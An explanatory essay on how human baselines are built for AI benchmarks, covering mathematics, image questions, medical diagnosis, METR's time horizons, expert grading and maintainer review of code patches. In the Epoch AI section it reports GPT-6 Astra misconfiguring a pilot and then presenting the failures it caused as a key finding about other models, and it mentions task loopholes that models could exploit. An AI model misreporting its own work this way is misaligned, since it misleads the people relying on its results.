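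Epoch AI concluded that a fair human baseline for the competition was between 20% and 30%. For the full benchmark it suggested 30% to 50%, and it expected AI systems to clearly exceed that range by the end of 2025. The competition supports the claim that one 2025 model roughly matched strong mixed teams working under a time limit. It is now mainly of historical interest, since Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists GPT-6 Astra as the leader on mathematics benchmarks and FrontierMath has changed. Its second version, released in June 2026, has 338 problems according to systems-analysis.ru, so a new model's score on it is not directly comparable with the teams' results.

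### Changing how people see the question

The studies of GPQA, virology and FrontierMath differ in too many ways to show how much any one test condition matters. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, varied the conditions while keeping the questions the same. Their participants were English-speaking adults rather than experts, and the task was to answer questions about images. The team took 96 items from each of ten benchmarks and reduced each item to two options, so guessing would score 50%. Most participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each of them saw items in all four conditions:

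| Image | Question | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shown for 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| Shown for 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Viewed for as long as the participant wanted | After the image | 75.8% |
| Viewed for as long as the participant wanted | Before the image | 81.0% |

In all conditions, participants saw the question again after the image disappeared. Knowing the question in advance raised scores by 5.2 points when participants could take their time, but by only 1.8 points when they had 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for an eye movement. The difference between the best and worst conditions was 14 points overall and 24 points on one benchmark of real-world scenes.

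Of the 20 models, 13 outscored people who glimpsed the image and then read the question, but only 6 outscored people who read the question first and viewed the image at their own pace. Kang and colleagues recommend the second condition as the standard reference because it best matches how models receive an image and a question, and because people agreed with one another most under it.

The number of answer options also had a large effect. On a subset of 192 items, human accuracy in the most favourable condition fell from 73.6% with two options per question to 57.8% with the original two to five. Most of that drop is probably due to fewer lucky guesses. If people either know the answer or guess, they knew about 47% of the answers with two options and 44% with the original options, where guessing alone would score about 25%. A human score from a two-option test therefore can't be compared with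 a model's score on the original questions, even when the images are identical.

Even in the most favourable condition, participants could not zoom in. They scored 60.6% at best on V\*, a benchmark that depends on small details in large images, while the benchmark's own published human score is 98.95%. The two figures come from different formats and sets of items, but a gap of 38 points suggests that the display limited people's scores. The six models that beat people in this condition include Qwen2.5-3B, a small and fairly old model. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend allowing people to zoom on items that depend on small details, or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

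Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the 20 models, scored 93.5%, well above all four human figures. This supports the claim that it does better than ordinary adults who answer the same questions, with the same options, while viewing the images on a fixed-size screen. People who could enlarge the images might do considerably better, but *HumanVQA* reports no figure for them.

### Physicians with and without reference books

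Microsoft's studies of medical diagnosis show a similar effect among professionals. The system under test, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors with different roles, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and challenging the leading theory. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, describes the design in detail. The team turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A physician or AI system starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. Another language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals only the findings that the physician or system requests.

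The researchers recruited 21 physicians in the United States and United Kingdom, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They received the same opening descriptions as the AI systems and used the same Gatekeeper, but could not consult search engines, language models or other online medical sources. Sessions had no time limit, but the researchers asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged speed. The physicians averaged 11.8 minutes per case.

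The physicians got 19.9% of their 764 diagnoses right, and the best physician got 41%. MAI-DxO got 79.9% right in one configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one, which combined the work of several simulated panels. OpenAI's o3, the model MAI-DxO ran on, scored 78.6% without the simulated teamwork, so the teamwork was not the main reason for the lead.

The AI systems' headline scores covered all 304 cases, while the physicians' covered only the 56 most recent. This did not exaggerate the AI systems' lead, because they tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. A more serious limitation is that the 764 diagnoses came from only 21 people and 56 cases. If the diagnoses were all independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points. The real margin is larger, but not nearly large enough to explain a gap of 60 points.

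The same grader, o3, scored the diagnoses from MAI-DxO and the human participants. This could have favoured MAI-DxO, which was also built on o3, so physicians at Microsoft independently graded 56 diagnoses from each group. They disagreed with the automated grader on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (*AI vs doctors*, 2025) objected that the study had taken away resources that modern medicine depends on, including textbooks and colleagues. They also considered 21 generalists too few to support broad conclusions. A model can look superhuman partly because the experts it is compared with were not allowed the tools they normally use.

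The study published in *Science* in October 2026 tested part of this objection. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that on the difficult cases, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. If the physicians in the two conditions were otherwise comparable, the critics were right that the restriction lowered physicians' scores, but references closed only 14 points of the 61-point gap.

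The choice of cases also affected the results. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) led with the finding that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, a ratio of 1.7. Journals choose teaching cases because they are unusual, and a system with broad knowledge has its greatest advantage on cases that a generalist may never have seen. The 2025 set also contained no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often a system would diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

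### Which restrictions make a fair comparison

Some restrictions are necessary for a valid test. Nori and colleagues barred search engines because physicians could have found the journal's published diagnoses online. Search engines also show AI-generated summaries, so a physician's score might partly have measured another AI system. The 22% is the relevant figure for what physicians could do unaided, which the researchers wanted to measure. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would learn more from the 36%, because its physicians can use reference books.

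Generalists often refer complicated patients to specialists, but neither Microsoft study included specialist teams. Nori and colleagues defend using generalists on the grounds that the cases covered too many branches of medicine for any single specialist, and they ask whether an AI system should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital team. A generalist working alone is a realistic comparison for a remote clinic with one generalist and nobody to consult, but too weak a comparison for a large teaching hospital.

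A team's score cannot be calculated from its members' individual scores. If each of five generalists had an independent 36% chance of reaching the right diagnosis, at least one would reach it in 89% of cases, compared with MAI-DxO's 83%. But the team would still have to recognise the right diagnosis among the wrong ones, and doctors with similar training tend to miss the same rare diseases. Specialists might do much better, or at least order the right tests sooner. The existing results support the claim that MAI-DxO is more accurate than individual generalists on simulated cases, but not that it is more accurate than a specialist team, which remains unknown.

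Restrictions can also make a baseline too strong for the claim someone wants to test. FrontierMath's entrants worked in teams on problems selected to suit them. A single mathematician facing the full benchmark would have neither advantage, so a model that lost to those teams might still have been more useful than any individual colleague.

It is becoming harder to measure a purely human baseline while allowing people their usual tools. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that physicians in practice may consult language models as well as books and colleagues. A study that permits this would measure people working with AI. That may be the right reference for deciding whether a new system improves on current practice, but it could not show how the system compares with people alone. In Microsoft's next study, which moves beyond simulated cases, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in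 Boston are to interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations.

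## Timing people on long tasks

A percentage score gives a ten-minute task and a two-day task equal weight. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model has a 50% time horizon of four hours if it has an estimated even chance of completing tasks that typically take skilled people four hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model spends on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

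### From working times to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks from three sources. They wrote 66 very short tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning research problems.

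The HCAST baseliners were professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating. They earned bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other baseliners. Baseliners and models had to reach the same target score to succeed at a task.

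METR combines the times from successful attempts with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. If one person succeeds in 2 hours and another in 8, the task's length is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours, while the ordinary average would be 5. People's times tend to differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted models' success better.

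Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, h is its 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

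The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model does better on very hard tasks, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* notes that an "80% horizon" can therefore mean the length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty, or on a task picked at random. The random-task horizon is shorter, because unusually hard tasks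 pull the average success rate down.

### How many human attempts lie behind the scale

The HCAST paper reports 563 attempts by 140 baseliners. For the HCAST tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, they had 286 usable successes from about 460 attempts. The other attempts failed or had problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Tasks with measured times averaged fewer than four successes each. For 21 tasks without a usable success, researchers estimated the length from evidence such as similar tasks and informal trial runs.

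RE-Bench gave people eight hours to score as high as they could, rather than measuring how long they took. The average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours became the pass mark for models. These baseliners could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than unaided people would have set.

In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR estimated that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. So a single eight-hour success could easily come from a task that typically takes three hours, or one that takes 24. Four independent attempts would narrow the factor of three to about 1.7.

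### What happens when people give up

Suppose a third person attempts the task from the earlier example and gives up after eight hours. METR drops the attempt, so the task's length stays at four hours, even though this person would have needed more than eight. Counting the attempt as exactly eight hours would raise the geometric mean to ∛(2 × 8 × 8), or about 5 hours. If the person would have finished after 16 hours, using that time would raise it to about 6.3.

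Dropping people's failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, which makes models look less capable. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst on long tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time.

They give two reasons for the choice. Estimating how people's success depends on time would take many more attempts per task. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. The payment scheme contributed to these failures, since a contractor who was stuck could earn more by guessing or quitting and moving on to another task.

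The baseliners' own results reflect these weak incentives. When Kwa and colleagues calculated the baseliners' time horizon the same way as a model's, it was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low and advise against comparing it directly with a model's horizon.

Some critics think METR should use the human failures anyway. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the human baseliners. Horizons measured this way doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The post argues that imperfect human data is still a better reference than an arbitrary success rate.

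This measure depends on where two curves cross, and when the curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either can move the crossing point a long way. The discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of only 35.9 minutes. The projected date for reaching human level would move much less, from early to late 2026. METR's measure is less sensitive to people who quit early, because it uses the times of those who succeeded and ignores the failure rate.

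ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated how much the dropped failures matter. Including them raised models' horizons by 28–47%, the same direction as in the worked example, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The correction is therefore substantial for estimates of what a model can do today, but can largely be ignored when estimating the pace of progress.

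### New hires and experienced staff

METR's baseliners were skilled but had never seen the project they were working on. To find out how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues timed contractors and METR staff on a handful of issues from a code repository that the staff maintained. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

The models' success rates on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. One issue required simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and none of the three models solved it in about 30 attempts.

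METR agrees that its ratings probably overestimate how long a task would take an expert who has the usual background knowledge. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. If an experienced employee were ten times faster, a two-hour horizon would correspond to 12 minutes of that employee's work. The sample is tiny, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance variation in the timings, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do an employee's full day of work.

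Most of the baseliners had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and Kwa and colleagues think they were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. Average engineers would take longer, which would raise the tasks' time ratings and the models' horizons. Kwa and colleagues also recalculated the results using only the baseliners they trusted most, then using only the best or only the worst time on each task, and found the results largely robust to such changes.

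### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

Some of these problems don't change the trend, because the formula depends only on the ratio of t to h. If every task takes people 50% longer than its rating, every model's true horizon is also 50% longer than its estimate. Suppose one model has an estimated horizon of 30 minutes and another, released a year later, has an estimated horizon of 4 hours, which is three doublings in a year. The corrected horizons are 45 minutes and 6 hours, which is still three doublings.

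An error that affects only some task lengths can change the trend. If only the long tasks are rated at half their true length, the later horizon rises from 4 hours to 8, while the earlier one stays at 30 minutes. The horizon then doubles four times in the year instead of three, so the doubling time falls from four months to three.

Kwa and colleagues found that guessed completion times had probably distorted their results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues whose annotators estimated how long each fix would take. METR timed people on four issues that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33, whereas the analysis had assumed about 4. On two issues in the 1–4 hour range, the guesses were about right. Underestimating the time needed for easy issues makes older models look weaker than they were and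 progress look faster. Time horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

METR's measured times may also be biased in the other direction. Reviewers watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. This overhead inflates the times for short tasks much more than for long ones, which makes older models look more capable and the trend look slower than if the times covered only the work itself.

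ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then have time ratings that are too short compared with the easier ones, and the trend would again look too slow. This is plausible because METR did try to match baseliners to suitable tasks, but the public data don't show who attempted which tasks, so nobody outside METR can tell how much it matters.

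Even a perfectly measured trend in time horizons may not describe steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for models. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it takes to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

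Errors in the doubling time affect forecasts far more than errors in a model's measured horizon. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, with a doubling time of 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

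### The longest tasks and the revisions of 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, revised the set of tasks. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also updated 53 tasks, 26 of which received new time estimates. Most of the faulty tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that a model could exploit. The revision moved most horizons, though generally within their earlier margins of error:

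| Model | Old horizon, in minutes | New horizon, in minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the old estimates show 4.7 doublings and the new ones 5.9. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the change to a somewhat different mix of difficulty among the new tasks, so the trend depends on which tasks are in the set as well as on how well METR times them.

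The revised set has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 have estimated lengths. The ratings are therefore least reliable at the top of the scale, where the newest models are. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

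Noise in the ratings also biases the longest ones upward. If many tasks truly take about eight hours and their ratings scatter in both directions, the longest ratings will mostly be overestimates. METR therefore suspected in a March 2026 note that most of the longest tasks have ratings that are too long, which would exaggerate the best models' horizons. A simulation suggested that correcting for this would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, but the method is so uncertain that METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. This bias acts in the opposite direction to the one from dropped failures, and no published analysis shows which is larger for the newest models.

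The estimated horizon also depends on the slope of the fitted curve. The curve predicts that a strong model will succeed almost every time on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fit flatter, which lengthens a top model's 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. The same month, METR corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure that had flattened every curve, and the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

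METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Excluding the minority of tasks that are publicly available reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model did very well on RE-Bench.

*how to game the metr plot* makes a related objection about earlier models. In 2025, the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range where METR had only 14 tasks, on publicly known topics. A developer could raise its score by training on those topics, perhaps unintentionally. A reply to the post concedes that individual estimates are noisy but points to the six-year trend and to similar exponential trends on other benchmarks. A critic responding in Transformer, a publication about AI, doubts that the other benchmarks are independent evidence, since many of their human times are annotators' guesses and developers train intensively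 for all of them. The SWE-bench Verified timings support the point about guesses but don't undermine the long trend on METR's own tasks, most of which have measured times.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the task set that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as more open-ended and far longer, by estimated human time, than the original ones. Kinniment and colleagues explain difficulty estimation and baselining in an appendix. Those methods matter a great deal for the new estimates because the earlier set had no task longer than 30 hours and few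 measured times above eight hours.

### Using the best expert instead of a typical one

*TasteVal*, the October 2026 test of judgement in designing AI experiments, keeps programming speed out of its comparison between people and models. Its eight tasks pose open-ended research problems, such as choosing the best training data for a small language model. The person or model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same separate AI agent writes and runs the code for everyone.

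People and models each had 40 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Before starting, each of the 24 baseliners spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, knowing only the general subject of the problem. This preparation gave them some of the context that critics say baseliners lack, although it can't replace months of work on one project. Baseliners could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

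*TasteVal* divides the amount of computing the expert baseline needs to reach a given score by the amount the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing as the experts' best attempts.

That result is more impressive because it compares the model with the best expert attempt rather than a typical one. Suppose three experts reach a score after 10, 20 and 40 hours of computing, and a model reaches it after 10. The model matches the best expert but needs half the experts' geometric mean of 20 hours. If people's times vary as much as METR estimates, the fastest of three equally able people tends to take about half as long as a typical person.

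Adding baseliners tends to make a best-attempt baseline harder to beat, but it makes a geometric mean more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Best attempts are suitable for testing a claim that a model outperforms strong experts. A scale of task difficulty should instead use a typical time, which doesn't depend on how many people METR hired.

The choice of measure can affect the trend even when the human attempts are the same. On *TasteVal*, the computing ratio of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. When the comparison with the same experts uses only final scores, the doubling time is 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching the experts' level than at going beyond it.

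### What long baselines cost

The average human run on *TasteVal* cost $9,123, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. Most of that went to salaries at $119 an hour, which implies roughly 75 hours of work per run. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the baseline for the eight tasks cost about $219,000.

Costs rise faster than task length, because people fail more often on long tasks and METR's method requires successful attempts. At the same wage, one attempt at a task lasting a working month costs nearly $20,000. If half of the attempts succeed, three successes cost about $119,000, and a set of 30 such tasks would cost about $3.6 million. Each attempt also takes at least a month, during which the models keep improving. Kwa and colleagues add that success on realistic long tasks is often too complex for a program to check, so people must also grade the results.

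The most common cheaper alternative to timing people is to ask an expert to estimate how long a task would take. METR did this for most of its longest tasks, although estimates have larger errors than measured times. Another option is to fix the working time, as RE-Bench does at eight hours. This limits the cost of each attempt, and every attempt is usable because people who don't finish still get a score. The results show what people achieve in that time, but not how long they would need to match a model that does better.

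Another option is to use older models as intermediate references. *TasteVal* compares very weak models with GPT-4 and recent ones with Claude Opus 5.0, then uses the measured gaps between the references to convert the results into human units. This avoids recruiting new people for every generation of models, but an error in any of those gaps carries over into the final figure.

METR has also begun to compare people who use different models, which requires no unaided baseline. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design directly measures how much more useful the newer model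 is to a researcher, and the time needed per person is known in advance. However, it can't show how either model compares with a person working alone.

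## Experts and models as graders of open-ended work

Tasks such as writing a legal memo, making a chart or replying to a worried patient have no single right answer, so evaluators can't grade them with an answer key. Most evaluators use either blind comparisons or rubrics instead. In a blind comparison, an expert chooses the better of two attempts at the same task, one by a model and one by a person, without knowing which is which. With a rubric, a grader checks one piece of work against a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points.

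Suppose a rubric for a memo advising a tenant gives 5 points for the correct notice period, 3 for citing the relevant clause of the lease and 2 for plain language, and subtracts 4 for inventing a law. A memo that explains the notice period correctly in plain language but never cites the clause scores 7 out of 10, however well others did. In a blind comparison, the same memo might beat a hurried lawyer's and lose to a careful one's. A win rate therefore depends on who wrote the competing work, and it doesn't show whether either piece was good enough to use. A rubric can define what is good enough, but it gives no credit for a useful point that its author didn't think of.

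### Blind comparison with professionals' work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used blind comparison to test seven models on work from 44 occupations. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each professional wrote a request based on real work from their job and supplied a finished product, such as a slide deck or spreadsheet. Every task went through at least three human reviews, including one by someone in the same occupation who confirmed that a colleague could complete it with the information provided.

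Other experts from the same occupations then graded the models on 220 of the 1,320 tasks. They saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and gave their reasons. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, worth about $86 at typical wages. If every comparison took that long, grading one model would cost about $170,000.

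The experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the best result of the seven models. Because this figure includes ties, parity with the professionals would be somewhat above 50%, depending on how common ties are. For example, if two equally skilled people tied in 10% of comparisons, each would win 45% and so would win or tie 55%.

The graders considered appearance as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDF files. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them removed the squares and raised its win rate by five points. Clients care about presentation too, so considering appearance isn't necessarily a fault in the grading, but it means a win rate doesn't measure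 correctness alone.

A model can also lose a comparison without failing the task. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was when it had lost to a professional's. The experts judged the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the ratings, better than the professional's in 23%, and acceptable but weaker in the rest, nearly half. By these ratings, a client could have used most of the losing work.

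A comparison with professionals can give a very different result on other kinds of work. In the Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance projects such as architecture, animation and web applications, people judge whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. A claim that a model "matches professionals" on some share of tasks should therefore specify which tasks.

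Blinding can fail even when the evaluator removes every label. Patwardhan and colleagues deleted model names from the filenames but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who recognises a model's style might mark the work down because a machine produced it, or favour it because they like that product.

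An evaluator can test the blinding by asking graders to guess which piece came from the model. Guesses that are right about half the time suggest that the blinding worked. A higher rate shows that graders can tell the two apart, but not that this changed their verdicts, because an obvious mistake can both reveal who wrote a piece and be a good reason to prefer the other one.

### Rubrics and a fixed standard of quality

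HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade replies to health questions. A model judge, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion, such as advising emergency care. OpenAI also published a set of physicians' judgements that other researchers can use to check a new judge. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical language models, used this set to check Gemma-4-31B, a freely downloadable model, as a judge.

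The set contains 29,511 judgements of whether a reply meets a criterion, spread over 3,671 conversations. Two to five physicians labelled each judgement. The usual measure of agreement is macro F1. For each verdict, "met" or "not met", F1 is twice the number of cases in which both graders gave that verdict, divided by the sum of the number of times each grader gave it. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The grader in the earlier example, which agreed with its expert on 88 of 100 answers but caught only two of the ten incorrect ones, has an F1 of 0.93 for passes and 0.25 for fails, which gives a macro F1 of 0.59.

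*MeditronFO* compared each physician's labels on HealthBench's set with those of the other physicians who had labelled the same case, and found a macro F1 of 0.672. The model judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 (95% interval 0.692 to 0.705). Physicians evidently disagree fairly often even when they judge the same reply against the same criterion. The model agreed with a typical physician slightly more than other physicians did, which is good evidence that it can apply these criteria about as well as another physician could. This comparison doesn't test whether the criteria cover everything that makes a reply safe or helpful.

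Epoch AI used a rubric to test whether models could do its staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research planning. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

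Epoch AI graded the work by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. A score of 100% meant that it would be willing to hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or returned all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have earned most of their points on the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models, though its own setup had caused them.

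In a November follow-up that tested newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index. Models that nearly tie on conventional benchmarks can therefore differ widely on open-ended work, at least by one employer's standards.

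The 17-point gap may matter even more than it appears to. Suppose work must meet all ten of a task's criteria. A model that met each one independently with a probability of 0.65 would complete about 1% of such tasks, compared with 14% for a model with a probability of 0.82. Real criteria aren't independent, but the example shows that a model's average can rise a lot before it completes many tasks to the required standard.

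The result also depends on the standard used. No model reached the level Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level it expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, its scores understate how much of the original work models can do, because they cover only the tasks that remain.

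### Grading human work by the same standard

A model's rejection rate depends on both the quality of its work and the strictness of the graders. If reviewers reject half of a model's submissions, a reader needs to know how many of a skilled person's submissions the same reviewers would reject. A blind comparison against human work already includes a human reference, and the evaluator knows in advance that equally good work would win equally often. With pass or fail grading, the evaluator has to measure the human rejection rate separately.

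METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automatic tests with expert review. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to decide whether a model's patch, a proposed change to the code, has fixed a software issue. To find out whether the software's maintainers would accept the patches that pass, METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

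METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches without telling the maintainers who had written each patch. The projects had accepted all 47 when they were new, and the benchmark treats them as correct, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them.

METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. On average, the models scored 34.9 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests before the adjustment, and 24.2 points lower after it. Nearly a third of the apparent shortfall therefore came from the maintainers' strictness or inconsistency. METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

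The adjusted scores are less precise than they look. With only 47 human patches, the 95% interval for the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate runs from about 55% to 81%. The example model's adjusted score could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62%, before counting any uncertainty about its own 34%. METR's published error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68% rate.

Dividing by the human rate also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. In the correction formula for an imperfect grader, the 68% estimates the maintainers' sensitivity, and METR assumes their specificity is 100%. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the model with a 34% acceptance rate would have a true score of about 41%, not 50%. Nobody has measured the maintainers' specificity, so the adjusted scores may be too high.

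Other features of the study could make the adjusted scores too low. Some maintainers may have recognised human patches that their project had already accepted, which would raise the human acceptance rate and make the adjustment too small. The human patches were also final versions, many of them revised over rounds of feedback, whereas each model had one attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the problems. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that a model's test score overstates how much of its code a project would accept as submitted.

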